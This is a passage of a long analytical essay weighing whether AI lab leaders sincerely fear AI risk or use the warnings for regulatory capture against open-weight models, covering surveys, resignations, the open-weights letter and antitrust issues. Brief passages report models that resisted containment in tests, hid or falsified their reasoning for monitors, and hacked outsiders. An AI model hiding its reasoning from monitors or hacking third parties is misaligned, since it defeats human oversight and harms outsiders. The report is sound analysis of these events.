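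Hedley's proposal resembles the second and third steps of Amodei's plan of September 2026. Anthropic's commercial needs can't have produced it, because Anthropic wasn't founded until 2021. But Amodei already worked for OpenAI, which would presumably have belonged to the coalition and might have benefited. In the remarks that Alexander quotes, Amodei didn't mention measures against distillation, the most commercially useful part of his present programme.

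Hedley remembered a different reaction from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The Random Archivist's *We Did Warn You* reports that Brockman and Altman published an essay called *People Must Remain in Control of the Future* on 30 November 2026. Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI призвала ограничить развитие "сверхразумного" ИИ* (2026) reports that they proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise only once they had reliable means of control. Brockman may have changed his mind because of the incidents of 2026. He may also have found the new position useful. Because he adopted it after OpenAI had become a business, the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

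The same is true of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. He warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both warned about AI before they helped found OpenAI in 2015. Musk said in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Altman called superhuman AI probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, some months before the founding. A critic could answer that Altman was already preparing to start a lab and that fear of badly run AI would help him recruit researchers and donors. That objection is harder to make about Amodei's debate in 2013.

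Altman's public emphasis has also changed several times:

- In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect advanced systems, require audits and restrict deployment, as Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI* recounts.
- In 2025 he published an essay so optimistic that Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up its thesis as "AI is all upside".
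- In April 2026 he wrote that laws would change through a democratic process that was "messy and slower than we'd like". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* set this against his warning of 2015 and found it strange to ask people to calm down.
- In October 2026 he told staff that he could accept either an independent global authority or a single shared global laboratory. He was terrified by a third possibility, in which one company used AI to eliminate its competitors.

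Altman could have become more worried because the evidence got worse, as it did with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. His optimism in 2025 is harder to explain, because the long-term danger he had described in 2015 had not gone away. Perhaps he thought researchers were learning to manage it, or perhaps optimism suited a company that was raising money. His early statements make it unlikely that he invented the fear to sell ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence of how much weight he gives it in any particular year.

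### Researchers who don't work for the labs

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, and it released the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 replies. Alexander says most of these researchers were academics with no company affiliation.

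Survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. With answers to three wordings of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median answer to the same question was 5%, although the mean was already 16.2%.

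The low response rate matters because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a 51% share among respondents would mean a true share of about 34%. If they were five times as likely, the true share would be about 17%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could bias the results the other way.

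A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at an event at Harvard nearly the same question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. Answers that shift by 56 years with the wording are rough opinions, and the probabilities of extinction are probably no more precise.

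Another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something nearer. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

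Alexander uses the survey to argue that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, but the survey can't support an exact comparison. The researchers who ran it think it underrepresents frontier labs, whose staff now publish less. It still shows that many people without a lab's financial interests consider the danger substantial, so critics can't treat the belief as so absurd that only money could explain it.

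Experts also held such views before the leading labs existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collected well-known people's estimates of the chance of "doom". They may have meant different things by the word, ranging from extinction to a permanent loss of power.

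| Person | Connection to an AI company | Estimated chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Runs xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | None with a major lab | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 46% |
| Yann LeCun | Runs his own AI company | Below 0.01% |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, give estimates close to Amodei's. Alexander calls both unaffiliated, which slightly overstates Hinton's independence, because he worked for Google until he resigned to speak about the danger. But Hinton has less to gain than Amodei from a rule that favours frontier labs.

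### What employees have signed, said and given up

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

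The signatories risked little by signing. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and the signatories asked for tools that would make pacing possible, which is less than asking employers to slow down immediately. The letter shows that concern about pace was common beyond a few leaders, but not what the signatories would sacrifice for it.

Resignations are better evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of killing everyone, left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Alexander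 thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity.

Someone who thought the danger was nonsense would need another reason to risk that much money, such as fame or anger at an employer. Neither fits everyone who has left. TheZvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster and cheaper AI chips at Google, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

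These sacrifices are direct evidence only of what the people who made them believe. Coxon and Kokotajlo distrust the companies they left, so their resignations don't show that Altman or Amodei is sincere. But Coxon also wrote of his former colleagues that the builders of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. His account is useful because he accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and had no obvious reason to flatter them.

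Other insiders confirmed parts of his account. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reported that, within days, the serving head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said publicly that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone in the next decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

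Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews therefore can't show how many people at the labs believe the warnings.

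In November 2026, Axios reported that, in private, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Its report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*. Some employees wanted to keep those models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. They said the models were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

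Neither company denied the concern. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anonymous sources can have their own purposes, and "many" doesn't specify how many there were. Still, the employees who spoke anonymously to Axios were at least as alarmed as their chief executives, and they should have been calmer if the public warnings were only a performance.

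*The Silent Consensus*, a personal essay on OpenAI's website, also suggests that insiders say less in public than they believe. It claims that many people in the industry quietly expect humans to lose their leading role in the economy and perhaps in politics, and that when they mention this at all, it is "usually in whispers". The essay describes a gradual loss of power, not sudden extinction, but a company exaggerating for effect would presumably want its staff to speak up.

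### Would a plot be foolish?

The labs' behaviour gives some support to Alexander's third argument, which concerns strategy. TheZvi points out that current employees seldom speak publicly about extinction because their companies discourage it, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He thinks this is especially true at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear for profit would have little reason to discourage the people who could spread it most convincingly from speaking. But it might want to control the message, because an employee who calls for a complete stop is less useful to it than a chief executive who calls for standards.

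The warnings have also turned people against the industry. A poll cited by TheZvi found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, blames much of the public hostility to data centres on two years of frightening predictions by the industry. A lab that meant its warnings to bring about favourable rules may instead face a ban on the data centres it needs.

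Investors may have minded less. Hot Air's hostile article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market. If that is right, the warnings did not ruin the sale. People also carry out foolish plans, so this argument is weaker than the documents from 2013 and the resignations.

### Why would a believer build the thing?

A common objection is that someone who thought AI might end humanity would not run a company that makes it. Erickson attributes this objection to David Sacks and Vice President JD Vance in *The Resurgent Doomers*. It would be decisive if stopping one lab stopped the technology, but many lab employees think that it wouldn't and that a careful developer should stay ahead of careless ones.

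Alexander defends a version of this reasoning. He would prefer a global pause but expects it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants the more careful labs to have as long a lead as possible to spend on making their models safe. TheZvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people building something that might kill everyone should stop, and should tell others to stop too. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, adds that the plan amounts to "we are the good guys", which openly power-hungry people could also say. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger seriously.

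So running a lab is compatible with fearing AI. But this explanation weakens Alexander's argument from early statements. Someone who expected AI to be dangerous and trusted himself more than his competitors had a reason to found a lab, which then gave him shares, investors and a lead to protect. The early statements are good evidence that he didn't invent his fear to help the business, but they don't make him a disinterested adviser on regulation.

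There is also a selection effect. Many people worried about AI in 2013, but only the ones who decided that building it was the right response now lead labs.

### When a sincere belief is convenient

Self-interest probably affects a lab leader's beliefs about his own company more than his beliefs about whether AI is dangerous. One of the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints in TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is about Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark may be true, but it also implies that whatever helps Anthropic win helps safety, which its employees would find very comfortable to believe.

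In another example from Calvin's list, Amodei treated the attack by OpenAI's agents as a grave warning, but when Anthropic's own models hacked outsiders, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests. It later partly retracted or revised the letter. The incidents may have differed, but a company is likely to look harder for an innocent explanation of its own accident than of a competitor's, even if nobody there is lying.

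When the Palisade interviewer raised the subject of marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

Experts with less money at stake disagree. Hinton and Bengio are worried. LeCun isn't, though he runs a company and so has money at stake himself. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of catastrophe. Three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60% to 80%, others called the evidence very weak, and still others said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

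Sceptics like LeCun may be right about the danger and still be wrong about people's motives. Several harsh critics of the labs think the fear is unfounded but sincere. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats the labs' staff as eccentrics who mean what they say. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses the same people of wanting to control the technology but calls most of them "genuinely sincere". These writers have no private information, but they accept that the labs are sincere even though calling them liars would have suited their argument better.

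### From a belief to a rule

This evidence bears on only the first of the four claims in the conspiracy reading, that the speakers do not believe their own warnings. That claim is very probably false for Amodei and probably false for Musk and Altman, though Altman's changes of emphasis leave more doubt about how much his fear affects his decisions. The early record is little help in judging Brockman and Wang. The full conspiracy reading requires all four claims, so it fails for any speaker who is sincere. The other three claims, that the labs coordinate, target open models and profit from the rules, could still be true even if the speakers are terrified of AI.

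Believing in the danger also doesn't settle what to do about it. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, even though half of the respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a different survey, in November 2026, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of that summer, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

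Even the most worried insiders disagree about remedies. Amodei wants companies and governments to agree on limits, while Irving thinks the companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own. Both are probably sincere, so a legislator choosing between their proposals would have to compare the effects.

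## Are the labs acting together against open models?

People who sincerely fear AI could still agree among themselves to get rid of cheap competitors. July 2026 is a good test of whether the labs are acting together, because the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and the large AI companies had to decide whether to object.

### Eleven days in July

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of the price, which unsettled investors and officials. By 20 July, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Amodei (2026) later noted these reports in *Our position on open-weights models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed safety standards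 for either.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, published on 22 July, reported that the two labs were "aligning" in Washington by warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline is stronger than the article's evidence, which shows the labs giving similar warnings but not agreeing to do so. An OpenAI spokesperson told the same reporters that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". The two labs had also just endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill.

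Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic still declined to sign, and on Monday 27 July Amodei published a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight AI. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* called Anthropic the only frontier lab to refuse.

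### The letter and the people who signed it

The signatories' first argument is economic. Open weights let a start-up or a university build on a strong model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition among many developers lowers prices.

They also argue that openness can make AI safer. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Outside researchers can find and fix faults in an open model, while a closed model may fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one breach could affect many people. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

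In the statement that Anthropic published, Amodei agreed with much of the economic argument but rejected two of the safety claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted testing to settle both questions.

The letter also defends distillation, which its signatories call a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. They ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They write that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but that targeted legal and commercial measures should address them. Amodei said he wanted the same thing.

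The letter's signatories don't explain where lawful distillation ends, so companies that disagree about this could all sign it. A lab whose terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on its answers might regard any such training as unlawful, while a start-up that had paid for the answers might think it had done nothing wrong.

Many of the signatories would profit from free models. As an invented example, suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a year on AI. If it pays a closed lab, $50,000 might cover computing, and the lab would keep the rest for research and profit. With a free model, the hospital could spend the whole $100,000 on computing. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, pointed out that open models could also bring in customers who would otherwise buy no AI, which would increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia.

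| Company | Response to the letter | Commercial interest in open models |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at the start | Sells the chips that run them |
| Microsoft | Signed at the start | Rents out computing power, but also has a partnership with OpenAI |
| Meta | Signed at the start | Has released open models of its own |
| Google | Signed over the weekend | Rents out computing power, but sells closed models |
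| OpenAI | Signed over the weekend | Sells closed models, but has released open ones |
| Anthropic | Declined | Sells closed models |

Google and OpenAI, the two companies in the table that first abstained and then signed, both sell closed models but have other reasons to favour openness. This roughly fits the mixed-motive reading, though six companies are a small sample and it is easy to find a commercial explanation after the event. Anthropic couldn't win over even its partners Amazon and Google, which both signed.

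People can support open weights without opposing large companies. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the open-weights letter and the employees' letter on pacing, published four days later, lead to the same outcome. In his view, open models would spread AI through the whole economy, while a few companies would help write the rules for the most advanced systems.

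### Did Anthropic ever ask for a ban?

Amodei says Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category, and he admits that a ban on Chinese ones would have protected American AI companies from competition. Evidence that he warned about open models wouldn't disprove his denial, but evidence that Anthropic asked for them to be prohibited would.

His critics mostly cite his warnings and his proposals that would have a similar effect. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* lists "open-source restrictions" as the first pillar of his programme. As evidence, it cites his call for the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and it traces that call to his remarks to the Senate about open-source models. It compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic could reach the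 market.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government stop or discourage the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, but it also warns against overly broad regulatory power. On 30 November, Amodei went further and suggested that the government should also be able to block training, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

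Whether such a power would amount to a ban depends on where regulators set the threshold. If they fixed it at Claude Mythos Preview's ability in April 2026, and no open model above that level could pass because users can remove its safeguards, open models would stop improving once they reached it. By April 2028 they would be two years behind the closed frontier instead of several months. Developers could still release weaker models, so the rule wouldn't ban all open models, but it would remove those that compete most closely with Anthropic's.

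Amodei has some answers to this. He doesn't assume that capable open models must fail, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. In a post on X that August, preserved by The Code/X Archive, he also said Anthropic had asked the White House and CAISI for stricter tests of frontier models than of models behind the frontier. He said Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining those catching up, which would hurt the frontier labs and help their challengers, "including open-weights!"

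If regulators adopted that version, it would be strong evidence against a plan to suppress open models. But a threshold that moves with the frontier fits awkwardly with Amodei's fear of misuse. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists, so a person with that fear should want a fixed threshold. A moving threshold would burden open developers less but also protect the public less. Amodei could combine the two approaches by giving developers behind the frontier a lighter test that still covered the worst dangers, but the effect on open models would then depend on how hard that test was to pass.

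His other two measures, restricting chips and stopping large-scale distillation, apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. In practice they would heavily affect open models, because Chinese developers currently dominate the field. Advocates of open models also told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on independently developed models.

The statement therefore appears to be true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Erick Erickson argued at length in a September column that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, but even he cited no request for a ban.

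Jake Gold, a software developer who believes Amodei is sincere, proposed a different test of Amodei's commitment in *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). He asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow development and cost Anthropic something. It would certainly cost Anthropic a great deal, since competitors could sell access to its models. But the law would also eliminate the diffusion lag for every model on sale. Labs that feared the spread of dangerous abilities and labs that feared for their revenue would both refuse to support it, so a refusal wouldn't help tell them apart.

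### Why OpenAI's signature is hard to read

OpenAI's signature on the letter may still be consistent with the report, days earlier, that it was aligned with Anthropic. The letter opposes premature restrictions and sweeping rules about distillation, but does not rule out targeted ones. OpenAI could sign it and keep asking for action against companies that copied its models without permission.

OpenAI had already warned policymakers about distillation. A spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. Axios reported that OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work. It could range from a short test that most open developers would pass to duties they could never meet.

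OpenAI has some interest in keeping open release legal because it has open models of its own, such as gpt-oss. This doesn't show that it wants strong open competitors, because a company can publish a weaker model and charge for its best one. Shepard notes that much of OpenAI's effort has gone into closed systems, which have to cover the cost of development.

OpenAI may have signed later than others because it needed a few days to approve the text, or because its leaders decided that being absent looked bad once most of the industry had signed. The letter contains no promise about what a signatory will release, so signing committed OpenAI to little. Brockman still warned about open models' hacking skills in August. OpenAI's signature is therefore evidence against a public alliance with Anthropic on this question, but weak evidence of what OpenAI asked for in private.

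### Talks the labs have admitted

"Coordination" can mean a secret agreement, private talks that the companies later acknowledge, or an open proposal to work together. The labs have certainly done the last two. They also have a standing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

In his September essay, Amodei openly called for coordination. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. So the talks began before the essay but became public after it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also carried Lehane's account.

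The companies' talks about safety are better evidence of coordination than the similarity of the labs' speeches, but they don't show that the companies discussed open models. The talks also began around the time when Anthropic and OpenAI were taking different public positions on the open-weights letter, so contact about safety evidently didn't produce a common position on open models.

On 30 November the heads of several labs made public statements within hours of each other. Amodei asked for laws on audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. Altman and Brockman published their proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that regulation was unavoidable.

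The labs may have planned the timing together, but 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, an obvious day for a statement about AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) described the two companies as acting separately. The four requests differed a good deal, and none of them, as Ya Libnan reports them, singled out open models.

Some coordination has taken place with government officials present. On 3 December US officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed dates for putting it into practice, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The six included Nvidia and Meta, which were among the first signatories of the open-weights letter, so it would have been hard for the companies to use the meeting to plan against open models.

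Erickson suspects a less direct kind of coordination. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he points out that some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. These links are a good reason to ask how independent the groups are, but they don't show that Anthropic directs them, because someone who fears AI might fund both a careful lab and a campaign. Erickson also disclosed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, so its conclusion shouldn't count as another expert opinion.

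### When safety looks like a cartel

A joint slowdown raises a legal problem even if every participant is honest. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Labs compete on how good their models are as well as on price. If they agreed to improve more slowly, a customer who pays $20 a month might get a better model every six months instead of every three. The customer would get less for the same price, much as if the labs had agreed to raise prices.

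American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits to competition. Public safety is hard to count in that comparison. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

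Some parts of the labs' plans carry less antitrust risk than others. Companies that warn each other about a security flaw can still compete as hard as before, and US antitrust authorities have said in the past that companies may share information about cybersecurity. A company can also invite evaluators into its own offices without any agreement with its competitors. A common testing standard is riskier, because the companies could write it to exclude a competitor, and a common limit on the pace of improvement is the riskiest. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, even a verified one.

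Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant ordinary technical discussions and Amodei meant discussions about the pace of AI development. Companies in a secret cartel would have a strong reason not to raise their coordination with the government.

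Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The regulations could keep new companies out, while the exemption could let existing ones stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies and signed the open-weights letter.

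David Sacks put it more bluntly and told the labs to stop pretending they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". After Amodei's November proposals, he argued that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that a big lab can spread over a single family of models, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. An exemption for less capable models would answer much of this objection. It might not cover a business that adapts a powerful open model, because the adapted version could need its own test. If every adapted version needed one, the rule would make open models much less useful without banning them.

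Some critics would object even if the labs were sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, least of all under the head of the company winning the race. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media called the proposed agreement a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China has an interest in opposing a plan that Amodei hopes will preserve the American lead.

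On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, their lawyers argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

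The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Altman and Musk publicly supported Amodei's idea, but Musk also doubted that research would slow, and the essay set no limit on pace that a company could accept or break. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The remark may well show that he knew an agreement on pace could be illegal, but it is less convincing as evidence that he had already made one.

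Many specialists think antitrust law doesn't need a special exemption for joint safety work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about a joint slowdown, and most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks the labs have more room to work together on safety than the argument about a waiver suggests.

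A limit set by Congress would avoid most of this problem, because the labs would be obeying a law instead of an agreement. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for a rule that would hurt their rivals. So antitrust law probably couldn't stop the labs from jointly asking Congress for strict limits on open models, though it could stop them from privately agreeing to slow down.

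### What the FTC is investigating

On 30 September, two weeks after Ferguson's remarks, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency is examining risks that the companies' technology may pose to consumers, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The timing could suggest a cartel inquiry, but that is not part of the investigation's known scope. An earlier FTC study, begun in 2024, concerned competition, but it dealt with partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers.

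*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and that the FTC expected to demand information from the companies within weeks. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the investigation began in the summer, so Amodei's September essay can't have prompted it. The agency has given few details and has not said whether it has found any violation. The inquiry could turn up documents about the labs' talks, but its existence is not evidence that they colluded.

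### What the split rules out

When officials were considering restrictions on open models, Google and OpenAI signed a letter opposing them, and Anthropic said publicly that a ban would do no good. This makes one version of the conspiracy reading very hard to defend, that the frontier labs campaigned together in public for restrictions.

The labs could still be secretly allied and faking their public split, but the split makes an alliance less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that secretly allied labs would take different sides in public 20% of the time and independent labs 50% of the time. Someone who began with even odds of an alliance should lower the probability to about 29% after seeing the split. Anthropic's behaviour is especially odd for a secret ally, because it could have signed the letter, as OpenAI did, and avoided a week of accusations. Its refusal suggests that it really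 disagreed with the letter, but doesn't show whether it disagreed because it feared misuse or because it depends on closed models.

The split is not evidence for or against an agreement on pace, a separate subject on which the labs have openly sought to cooperate. Each lab could still favour rules that would hurt open developers without coordinating with the other, OpenAI through its undefined national framework and Anthropic through a fixed threshold that open models can't pass. An open-weight developer shut out by one company's lobbying would be no better off than if the labs had acted together.

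## What do the labs support when the rules would bind them?

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. A month later, Time magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed that his company had argued in Brussels in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The label mattered because the European Union's AI Act puts strict duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, on high-risk systems. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties.

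OpenAI had a fair argument, since the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the second use is likely to damage someone's prospects. But its preferred wording also moved most of the duties from OpenAI to the businesses that bought its models. Altman risked little by asking the Senate for licensing, because Congress had no licensing bill close to a vote. The wording a lab requests for a bill that may pass is better evidence of the rules it wants.

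### California's first attempt and its second

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the first American bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every start-up. Developers would have been liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and they would have needed a way to shut a model down completely. Legislators later limited the shutdown requirement, which no open-weight developer could have met, to copies under the developer's control.

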